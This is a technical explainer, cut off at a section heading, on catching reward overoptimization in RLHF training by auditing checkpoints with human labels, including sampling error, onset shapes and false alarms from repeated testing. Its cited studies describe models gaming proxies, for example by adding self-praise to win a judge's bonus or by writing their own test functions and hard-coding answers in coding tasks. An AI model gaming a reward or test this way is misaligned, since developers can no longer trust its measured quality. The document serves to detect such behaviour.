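# Detecting drift between a reward proxy and human judgment across training checkpoints: sequential tests, control charts and label budgets

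## What do human audits of training checkpoints measure?

Reward overoptimization occurs when a model trained to maximise an automatic score keeps raising that score after people stop finding its outputs better, or begin to find them worse. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To detect it, developers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and have people grade a sample of outputs from each. The statistical problem is to decide early, from a short and noisy series of grades, whether quality has stopped improving as the score rises.

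### Proxy rewards and gold labels

The automatic score is the proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect human choices between pairs of outputs, train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts this way in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Other systems use the score from an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs against written criteria.

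Either kind of proxy contains errors. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists several sources, including reward models that cannot fit human preferences and reward models that overfit their training data. Training then selects for high-scoring outputs, including some that score highly by mistake. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus noise. The score becomes misleading when the average bias term rises but average true quality does not. They induced this deliberately by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an output showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Models exploited the bonus in six of eight settings.

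Stiennon and colleagues optimized models against an early reward model to varying degrees, then asked labellers to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

A gold label is a trusted but expensive judgment of one output, usually made by a person. The cost depends on the task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per human label for spotting hate speech in TikTok comments, while *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimates that 51 lawyers' time was worth $48,500 for about 3,070 judgments of legal work, or roughly $16 each. Annotators' time can be a tighter limit than money. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), a plain choice between two long responses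 took an annotator 419 seconds, so 100 such choices would take nearly 12 hours.

Training uses judgments far faster than a human annotator can make them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) drew 192 prompts per training step and compared two stories for each, over about 460 steps. An automatic judge made the run's roughly 88,000 comparisons, which would have taken human annotators more than 10,000 hours at 419 seconds each. Researchers who study overoptimization often replace the human gold labels too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human graders because accurate estimates of small effects need so many labels.

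Practitioners disagree about whether people should grade model outputs before training ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human evaluation only for choosing the final model, because it is slow and expensive. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) argues that only fresh human labels on the trained model's own outputs can reliably reveal when the proxy diverges from human judgment. The company collected these labels every two weeks, on 200–300 prompts answered by its latest checkpoints. Five annotators judged each pair of responses, and the label was the mean of the three judgments that agreed most.

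### The series and its vocabulary

An audit is the grading of a random sample of one checkpoint's outputs with gold labels. The result is an audited mean, such as the share of outputs that pass. A simple model of the series has the true mean sitting at a level μ₀ until the onset τ, the first checkpoint at which proxy and gold begin to diverge, and falling by a fixed amount δ at each checkpoint from then on:

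μₜ = μ₀ for t < τ, and μₜ = μ₀ − δ(t − τ + 1) for t ≥ τ.

The drift rate is δ. An alarm before the onset τ is a false alarm. A later alarm has a detection delay T, the number of checkpoints between the onset and the alarm. Delay matters because optimization continues in the meantime.

Real onsets are less sharply defined than τ. Wang, Hao and colleagues had both the biased and the unbiased score at every step, but still needed a convention to date the onset. They chose the first step at which the smoothed gap between the scores and the smoothed share of high-scoring outputs that showed the shortcut had both crossed their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds and kept the most frequent result. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478 across runs. In one run, the different thresholds gave dates within a few steps of each other, while in another the dates ranged from step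 301 to step 443. An auditor with a few human labels per checkpoint cannot expect to date an onset more precisely than that.

### Sampling error

The mean of n independent audit labels, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard error of σ/√n, which is the typical distance between the audited mean and the checkpoint's true mean. For pass/fail labels, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate. The corresponding σ peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5 and is still 0.49 when p = 0.6. For pass rates in this range, 100 labels give a standard error of about 0.05 and a 95% interval that extends almost ten percentage points to either side. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. Reflection AI's 200–300 prompts would give a standard error of about 0.03 if each pair counted as one win or loss.

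Several sources of noise contribute to σ. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from sampling prompts that vary in difficulty, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers to the same prompt. Human grading adds more noise. Labellers in the summarization study agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one preference dataset had received ratings across the entire scale. If grading errors are random and independent, they only increase σ, and collecting more labels reduces their effect on the estimated mean. A lasting change in the graders' standards shifts the mean itself.

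The formula σ/√n also fails when labels come in clusters, such as several outputs for one prompt or long runs of labels by one grader. Miller found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small in typical evaluation pipelines.

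### The gold mean, the gap and the win rate

The simplest chart plots the mean gold score. A fall in this mean indicates that the model has become worse by the graders' own standard, and no unit conversion is needed. But the mean should rise while training works, so the baseline isn't flat, and a test that looks only for a fall will miss cases where quality levels off while the proxy keeps climbing, which is already a divergence.

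As the proxy score rises, the proxy–gold gap (the mean proxy score minus the mean gold score) widens whether the gold score stalls or falls. Software can compute proxy scores for thousands of outputs, so nearly all the noise in the gap comes from the gold scores. Both scores must be on a common scale. A typical reward model is trained on differences, and its predicted probability that people prefer output A to output B depends only on r(A) − r(B), so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model so that the untrained policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxy to fit the gold model's preferences on held-out data. Stiennon and colleagues used a more direct scale, plotting the predicted and actual rates at which people preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries.

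Some proxy and gold scores cannot be subtracted from each other because they are on separate scales. Raychev and colleagues rated snapshots of their models every ten steps by Elo, a scale computed from wins and losses in pairwise contests, once with the proxy judge and once with a gold judge. An Elo of 800 under one judge has no fixed relation to 800 under the other. The gold ratings are still informative by themselves, since they show that one policy peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The gold judge was a language model that matched the preferences implied by Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. It is unknown whether readers would have agreed with it about the later, machine-written stories.

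Even on a common scale, a widening gap need not mean harm. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selection on the proxy then raises the expected gold score by only

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

of a point for each point of proxy. If the two variances are equal, the gold score gains half a point per point of proxy, and the gap grows from the first step although quality improves throughout. A chart of the gap thus needs a baseline slope, estimated from early checkpoints, and the auditor looks for a departure from that slope.

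The win rate against a frozen reference avoids most of these difficulties with units. Graders see two answers to the same prompt, one from the current checkpoint and one from a fixed source, and choose the better one. The source can be an early checkpoint, another model, or human writing. In the summarization study, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on human feedback won 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries, while a conventionally trained model ten times its size won 43%. These win rates are easy to interpret, and they stay comparable as long as the reference and the grading instructions don't change.

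If the reference almost always loses, the win rate has no room to rise, and a moderate decline in quality from a very high level may barely change it. Wang adds that comparing checkpoints through a common reference loses information. When two neighbouring checkpoints are very similar but both differ greatly from the reference, comparing them directly would be less noisy. The win rate also doesn't measure the proxy, so an auditor has to read it alongside the proxy score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* calls a rising reward-model score with a flat win rate a red flag.

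### Reusing the same prompts

An auditor can draw new prompts for each audit or use the same ones for every checkpoint. Reusing prompts makes comparisons between checkpoints less noisy, because a prompt that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the other, and its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In Miller's notation, reuse lowers the variance of the difference between two mean scores by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the expected scores of checkpoints A and B on the same prompt and n is the number of prompts.

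Miller's illustrative assumptions are that labels are pass/fail and that the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Data noise then contributes 1/12 to the variance of a label, and prediction noise contributes 1/6. If two neighbouring checkpoints have the same chance of passing on each prompt, reusing the same prompts removes the data noise from their difference. With 100 prompts, the standard error of that difference drops from 0.071 to 0.058. The gain is useful but limited because each checkpoint still generates a new answer to each prompt, so the prediction noise remains.

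Averaging over checkpoints reduces the noise that remains after pairing. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using 500 software problems. The difference between the runs was indistinguishable from noise in an unpaired analysis. It rose to 1.7 standard errors when results were paired by problem, and to 3.5 when each problem's results were also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. A program marked those answers, so adding more required only computation, whereas each additional answer in a human audit needs another label. Averaging over labels already collected requires no new ones, but it makes the timing of any change less precise.

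Audits that reuse the same prompts are not independent. Under the assumptions above, the average difficulty of a fixed set of 100 prompts is typically off by 0.029, and every audit shares this error. The audits then scatter around the wrong level with a standard deviation of 0.041, and any two of them have a correlation of one third. The shared error cancels when the auditor compares later checkpoints with earlier ones on the same prompts, but it looks like a lasting shift when the auditor compares them with a target fixed in advance. The scatter between audits also understates the uncertainty about prompts in general, which is Wang's objection to reading significance off a training curve. The auditor also learns nothing about damage on the kinds of prompt that the set leaves out.

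### A running example

In an example run with 40 checkpoints, auditors collect 100 win/loss labels at each checkpoint against a fixed reference. They use new random prompts each time, so the audits are independent. The true win rate is 0.60 up to checkpoint 20. It then falls by 0.01 per checkpoint (the drift rate), from 0.59 at checkpoint 21 (the onset) to 0.40 at checkpoint 40, while the proxy reward keeps rising. An alarm at checkpoint 31 would have a delay of 10 checkpoints, by which point the true win rate would be 0.49. The 4,000 labels would cost about $64,000 at the lawyers' rate of $16 per judgment, or $332 at the crowd workers' rate of 8.3 cents.

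Compare the audits at checkpoints 20 and 21. Each has a standard error of 0.049, so their difference has a standard error of √(0.049² + 0.049²) ≈ 0.069, seven times the fall that the auditor hopes to see. The later audit shows the lower win rate in about 53% of cases, the same rate in 6% and a higher one in 41%. A conventional test at the 5% level gives a significant result about 5.2% of the time, against 5% if nothing had changed. Miller's sample-size formula yields the number of labels that would make such a comparison informative. To detect a fall of 0.01 with 80% probability, each of the two audits needs

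n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.48 / 0.01² ≈ 38,000 labels.

Reusing prompts, even in the favourable case above, would save only about a third of them.

Comparing checkpoint 20 with a more distant one helps slowly:

| Later checkpoint | True win rate | Fall since checkpoint 20 | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 5% |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 30% |
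| 35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 82% |

Pooling labels across many audits gives far more evidence than comparing any two audits. The average win rate is 0.60 over the first 20 audits and 0.495 over the last 20, a difference of nearly seven standard errors. But this calculation assumes that the auditor knows where to split the series and is willing to wait until training ends.

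## Does the divergence come gradually or suddenly?

In the running example, the win rate falls by the same amount at every checkpoint. Real declines can be faster, slower or confined to a few prompts, and the best detector depends on which of these occurs. An auditor may detect a large, sudden drop in a single audit but has to combine many audits to detect a slow decline.

Experiments have shown both gradual and sudden divergence. When the proxy is a reward model trained on preference data, average quality typically rises, levels off and then declines slowly. If the proxy contains a specific loophole, the model may rarely use it for hundreds of training steps and then use it widely within about a hundred more.

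### The slow curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the slow decline. Their gold labels came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. This divergence is zero when both models give every output the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The gold scores followed simple curves as a function of d = √KL.

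The experiments covered two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the model itself stays the same: it writes n answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model. If the gold score starts at zero, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where log is the natural logarithm, a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly that gain erodes. Each method has its own values of a and b.

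Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives extrapolated less well or needed an extra parameter.

An auditor needs to know how fast d grows to read the reinforcement learning curve as a series of checkpoints. In these experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and checkpoints taken at regular intervals are roughly evenly spaced along the curve. Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward. Here, a strong enough penalty made the divergence level off, and the gold score settled at an earlier point on the same curve, as if training had stopped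 early.

### What happens around the peak

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero:

R′(d) = a − b·log d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1).

The gold score at the peak is b·d*. Writing x = d/d* for the distance travelled as a multiple of the distance to the peak removes both coefficients:

R(d)/R(d*) = x(1 − log x).

Every run that follows the formula therefore declines in the same way relative to its own peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at a/(2b), and the corresponding ratio is x(2 − x), which falls faster:

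| Distance past the peak | Share of the gain lost, reinforcement learning | Share of the gain lost, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 25% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 11% | 25% |
| 100% | 39% | 100% |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues could not fit it precisely, but found that it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is s, the slope of the proxy–gold gap is

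s − a + b(1 + log d).

This slope increases steadily with d and equals s at the peak, where the gold score is flat. The gap is therefore already widening before quality starts to fall, and it has no kink at the peak that a detector could find. Any onset date is partly a convention. The peak is a natural choice because training past it makes the model worse.

Suppose the win rate in the running example followed this curve, starting at 0.50 and peaking at 0.60 at checkpoint 20. It would be 0.597 at both checkpoint 15 and checkpoint 25, although the KL divergence would almost triple between them. By checkpoint 30, the win rate would have fallen 0.011 from its peak, about as much as the original example loses in one checkpoint, so an alarm that came ten checkpoints late would do less harm.

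Forecasting the peak from early audits is difficult because d* depends exponentially on a/b. If a/b is 3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55. If the auditor's estimate of that ratio is 10% too low or too high, the forecast is 30 or 99. Gao and colleagues could describe a trend across proxies because a stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning and b fell smoothly as the proxies became larger, but they could label as many outputs as they liked with a gold model.

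### What later scaling studies add

The same formula also fits results from some training methods that use no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, including direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's judgments of the summaries as the gold standard. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted them well.

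However, a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The two forms agree near the peak but differ greatly beyond it. At twice the peak distance, the quadratic implies that the model has lost all of its gain, while the other form implies a loss of 39%. The data are therefore stronger evidence for a rise followed by a fall than for any particular rate of decline.

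The peak can also come very early. With loose KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the training data and then deteriorated. An auditor who first looked halfway through would have seen only the decline. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference to where the gold score peaked. The results may differ because, in direct alignment, the language model also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker proxy.

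Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data affects the achievable gain. They modelled optimization as choosing among candidate answers with normally distributed gold scores, using information from M pairwise comparisons. In this model the largest achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, KL).

The gain first rises with √KL, much as in the earlier work, and then reaches a ceiling set by the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons raise log M by only 2.3, so the gain reaches its ceiling only about 2.3 units of KL divergence later. More preference data should therefore delay the onset of divergence only slightly.

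To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best gold score followed √(log M) closely, and far better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form remains open. They optimized by selecting or reweighting sampled answers, and did not test policy training or human preferences. Their theory gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable gain, but it doesn't determine how fast quality falls when optimization continues too long.

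### Sudden onsets with a known loophole

All these curves come from settings where the proxy's errors were those of an ordinary reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might break down for more capable models that actively manipulate the proxy, perhaps with abrupt changes in behaviour. Abrupt changes also occur without such manipulation, when a small model finds a simple feature that earns extra reward.

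Wang and colleagues knew that feature in advance, because they had added a bonus for it to an LLM judge's score. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either instruction following or health questions. The bonus rewarded specific words, blessing phrases (a "tone" bias), self-praise or a fixed format. An unmodified version of the judge supplied the reference for quality.

The thresholds in their onset rule were 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% for the share of top-scoring outputs containing the shortcut. The table gives the onset for each run and the range of dates across all the combinations:

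| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Instruction following | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instruction following | Format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

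The range covers the time between crossing the loosest and the strictest thresholds, so a narrower range means a more abrupt change. In four of the six runs, it was 14 steps or fewer. The shortcut then continued to spread, with its use rising by at least 40% (presumably percentage points) over the 100 steps after onset in every run except the one with the format bonus.

The format shortcut spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the format being harder to produce. When they explicitly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the required format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. Varying the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 hardly changed the speed of the spread, although the spread started earlier with a larger bonus.

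The onset of exploitation seemed to depend on whether the feature already accompanied good answers. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers than in successful ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The features it exploited earliest had little or no such disadvantage. With only six runs, this pattern is limited evidence, but it suggests that a proxy's flaw can go unexploited for a long time because ordinary learning works against it.

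No hacking appeared with the tone bonus for instruction following or the format bonus for health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced these features in those tasks and might have discovered the bonus with more training. The proxy had the same kind of flaw in these runs as in the others, so a long period without hacking doesn't show that a proxy is sound.

Whether the divergence looks gradual or sudden also depends on how often the auditor checks. If a shortcut spreads to another 40% of outputs over 100 steps, audits 100 steps apart will show a single jump, while audits every ten steps will show a rise of about four percentage points each time.

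The effect on quality can be less dramatic than the spread of the shortcut. The starting model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark, and a model trained with the unbiased judge reached 47.4. The models that exploited the tone and word bonuses finished at 43.2 and 44.4. Only the self-praising model finished below the starting model, at 36.1. An auditor who compared the final models with the starting model would have missed two of the three failures.

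These runs are a deliberately simple case, with one artificial flaw and a large reward for exploiting it. An ordinary judge may have many smaller biases. If the model began exploiting them at different times, the small jumps could add up to roughly the slow curve.

### Onsets vary between recipes and between seeds

Coding tasks are a second source of evidence, because software can check every output. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 training runs on programming problems, using 33 combinations of model and training settings, or recipes. The models had 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the loophole let a model earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing it. In the others, a model could do so by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

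They defined the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs were hacks. An onset defined this way comes much later than the one in the running example, because quality may have been falling for some time before hacks reach that share.

A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. The order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate also affected the timing. Generating more answers per prompt tended to make the onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the hack and have it reinforced. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues chose four prompt orders for their low predicted risk, and the onset came 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orders.

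Onsets varied even when only the random seed changed. Deng and colleagues trained ten runs for each of eight recipes and repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five. The median onsets of the two groups differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the recipe that left the most hack-prone prompts until last. One recipe showed no difference, probably because its runs ended before half of their outputs were hacks, in which case the final step counts as the onset. Without that recipe, the average would be 27%. If five earlier runs had a median onset at step 200, the median of five more would typically be about 50 steps away, and a single new run could be further off. Past runs can therefore suggest when to expect hacking, but they are a weak basis for deciding when to start auditing.

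A simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to ten runs of the smaller model did better, predicting the larger model's median onset of hacking to within 11.3% on average across the eight recipes. It also ranked the recipes well by how soon hacking took over, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 is a perfect ordering). But fitting it required a program that could recognise each hack, and such a program is rarely available for a loophole nobody has noticed.

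The design of the simulator suggests why hacking can seem sudden. The simulator tracks the log-odds of each behaviour, the logarithm of how likely that behaviour is relative to the alternatives, and each training step shifts them. If the log-odds of hacking rise by a constant amount per step, the share of hacks takes about as long to grow from 0.1% to 1% as it does from 1% to 10%, or from 10% to 50%. The first two stages together can lower the pass rate by at most ten percentage points, and the third can lower it by another 40. Hacking that grows this way begins long before an audit of the average pass rate is likely to reveal it.

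### Failures that the average hides

A smooth average can also conceal abrupt changes on individual prompts. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer described a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The curves become smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

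In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) compared answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. The models were about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Two LLM judges rated the answers for helpfulness, and Abahana counted reward hacking whenever a prompt's proxy score rose while the main judge's score fell. This happened in 127 of 1,920 comparisons. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed this pattern but the checkpoint averages never did. The 95% confidence interval for that share is 0 to 50%, so the study provides little evidence of how common such hidden failures are.

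Some of these cases may be noise. Both scores changed in 448 comparisons, and the four combinations of rises and falls occurred 127, 100, 99 and 122 times. If the direction of each change had been a coin flip, each combination would have occurred about 112 times. Scores moved in opposite directions somewhat more often than they moved together, but counting individual cases cannot distinguish harmful training from chance variation in one answer and one judge rating. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2 points, the number of cases fell from 127 to 86, and the checkpoint averages no longer showed any reward hacking.

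Abahana also trained a model to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.821, so it gave a future case a higher risk score than a non-case about 82% of the time. Because cases were rare, only about one in six of its warnings was correct. The train–test split was random, so the same prompt could appear in both sets. The model may therefore have learned which prompts tended to fail, and it may do worse on new ones.

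The most influential predictor linked a high earlier judge score to higher predicted risk and a high earlier proxy score to lower predicted risk. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because an answer that gets a high judge score by chance will probably get a lower one next time, and an answer that gets a low proxy score by chance will probably get a higher one. The AUC may therefore partly reflect chance fluctuations rather than early signs of damage.

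The average win rate can hide a severe failure on a small share of prompts. If a failure affects 5% of prompts and reduces the win rate on them from 0.60 to zero, the overall win rate falls only to 0.57. If the win rate on the remaining prompts also rises by just over three percentage points, the average doesn't change at all. Localized failures may also spread. In the coding runs with visible examples, hard-coded answers were initially much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples, but they eventually dominated. The SimHack simulator models this spread by making a behaviour reinforced on one prompt more likely on others.

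### Four shapes to detect

These results suggest four shapes against which to compare detectors. They are simplifications, and a real run may combine several.

In a **step**, the mean falls from μ₀ to μ₀ − Δ at the onset and stays there. This approximates a shortcut that spreads between two audits.

In a **linear ramp**, the mean falls by δ at each checkpoint, as in the running example. A shortcut that spreads over several audits resembles a ramp until it levels off.

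In a **slow curve after a peak**, the mean follows

μₜ = μ_start + G·x(1 − log x), with x = t/t*,

where t* is the checkpoint at the peak and G is the gain up to that point. This is the reinforcement learning curve of Gao and colleagues, with evenly spaced checkpoints and a win rate that follows the gold score.

If a rare failure lowers the win rate by D on only a fraction q of prompts, the mean win rate across all prompts falls by just qD.

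The table applies them to the running example, where checkpoint 20 is the last before the decline. The step is 0.10, the slow curve rises from 0.50 to its peak of 0.60, and the rare failure reduces the win rate to zero on 5% of prompts.

| Shape | Fall by checkpoint 21 | By 25 | By 30 | By 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Linear ramp | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Slow curve | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.039 |
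| Rare failure | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With 100 labels per audit, the standard error is 0.049. The step is about twice that size from the first audit after onset, and the ramp reaches the same size after ten checkpoints. The slow curve and the rare failure stay below one standard error for the whole run, so detecting them from the overall mean requires many more labels or combining many audits. On the affected prompts, however, the rare failure causes a fall of 0.60, twenty times the fall in the overall mean.

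## Why does checking the scores repeatedly produce false alarms?

Even in a healthy run, an audit will sometimes show an apparent decline by chance. A test at the 5% level limits this risk to 5%, but only if the auditor runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Peeking means applying such a test to every new batch of data and stopping at the first significant result. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the risk over the whole run exceeds 5%, often by a wide margin.

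Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about repeated checking back to Feller, who in 1940 noticed the problem in research on extra-sensory perception. They also cite a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, warn that the same problem arises when developers use human labels to check an updated model. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling test of LLM scores raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free series from one dataset and 67% from another.

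### Testing each audit by itself

Suppose the auditor in the running example knows that the healthy win rate is 0.60 and tests each audit's 100 new labels against it. A result of 50 wins or fewer, or 70 or more, is significant at roughly the 5% level. Because the audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k healthy audits is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The chance of at least one false alarm is 64% over the 20 healthy checkpoints before the onset of drift, and 87% over a run in which all 40 are healthy. The average run length γ, the mean number of audits up to the first false alarm, is only 20. An auditor who looks only for falls can instead set the limit at the lowest 5% of results, but the chance of a false alarm is the same.

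A stricter limit solves this problem but slows detection. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm probability by the number of tests, which leaves 0.125% for each of 40 audits. An audit then raises an alarm only if its win rate is at least 3.23 standard errors from 0.60, which on the low side means 44 wins or fewer. With the decline of 0.01 per checkpoint, an alarm becomes more likely than not by checkpoint 32, when the true win rate is 0.48.

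### Retesting the pooled labels

Many auditors would instead pool all the labels collected so far, which gives a more precise estimate. They would test 100 labels after the first checkpoint, 200 after the second, and 4,000 after the last. Let Z*(i) be the result of audit i alone, measured in standard errors from the healthy win rate. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, write the pooled result after k equal batches as

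Z(k) = [Z*(1) + … + Z*(k)] / √k.

Consecutive tests share most of their labels. The correlation between the pooled results after j and k audits, with j < k, is √(j/k). This is 0.71 for the first two tests and 0.99 for the last two of 40. If the 39th test gives no alarm, the 40th probably won't either, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than they would if the tests were independent.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how quickly they accumulate. One of their questions was whether the risk becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm when every test uses the 5% level, as Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, and the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* report their results:

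| Number of tests | Normally distributed data | Pass/fail data, tested after every label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2% | – |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | – |

Pass/fail data give fewer false alarms because a handful of labels can't produce a result at exactly the 5% level. If wins and losses are equally likely, five losses in a row have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%, so no alarm is possible before the sixth label. This effect is much smaller when each audit adds 100 labels, so the column for normal data fits the running example better. Interpolating in that column gives a false-alarm risk of about 30% for 40 healthy checkpoints, compared with 87% when the auditor tests each audit separately.

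Switching to a 1% significance level reduces the risk but doesn't stop it from growing. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated the pass/fail case and found that 5.7% of series had produced a false alarm at this level by 120 labels and 6.6% by 150.

### Why any fixed threshold eventually fails

If the auditor keeps checking forever, a false alarm is certain, as Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference*. After the pool grows tenfold, the original labels make up only a tenth of it, and the new pooled result has a correlation of just 0.32 with the old one. Each tenfold increase therefore gives the pooled result a largely independent chance to cross the threshold, and an endless run contains infinitely many such chances.

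The table fits this explanation. Among series of normal data with no false alarm in the first 10 tests, 22% have one by the 100th test. Among those with none in the first 100 tests, 25% have one by the 1,000th.

The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the pooled result strays. If nothing has changed and the audits are independent with equal variance, then with probability one

lim sup |Z(k)| / √(2 log log k) = 1 as k → ∞.

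The pooled result keeps returning to values near √(2 log log k), however long the series runs. This quantity grows without limit, so the pooled result must eventually cross any fixed threshold.

The expression √(2 log log k) grows very slowly. It reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for a 5% test, only after about 920 audits, and it reaches 3 only after about 10³⁹. An individual series can cross these values much earlier, and more than half cross 1.96 within 1,000 tests. For a run of 40 checkpoints, the table is therefore more informative than the limit.

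A threshold must rise with the number of looks to control false alarms in a run of unlimited length. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) also concludes that no constant significance requirement can work for such a test. *Sequential Nonparametric Testing with the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (2015) tested rising thresholds on simulated coin tosses. The cumulative false-alarm rate was still climbing at the end of the simulation when the multiplier on the iterated logarithm was 2, but stayed below half the permitted rate when it was 2.2.

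### Limits for a planned number of looks

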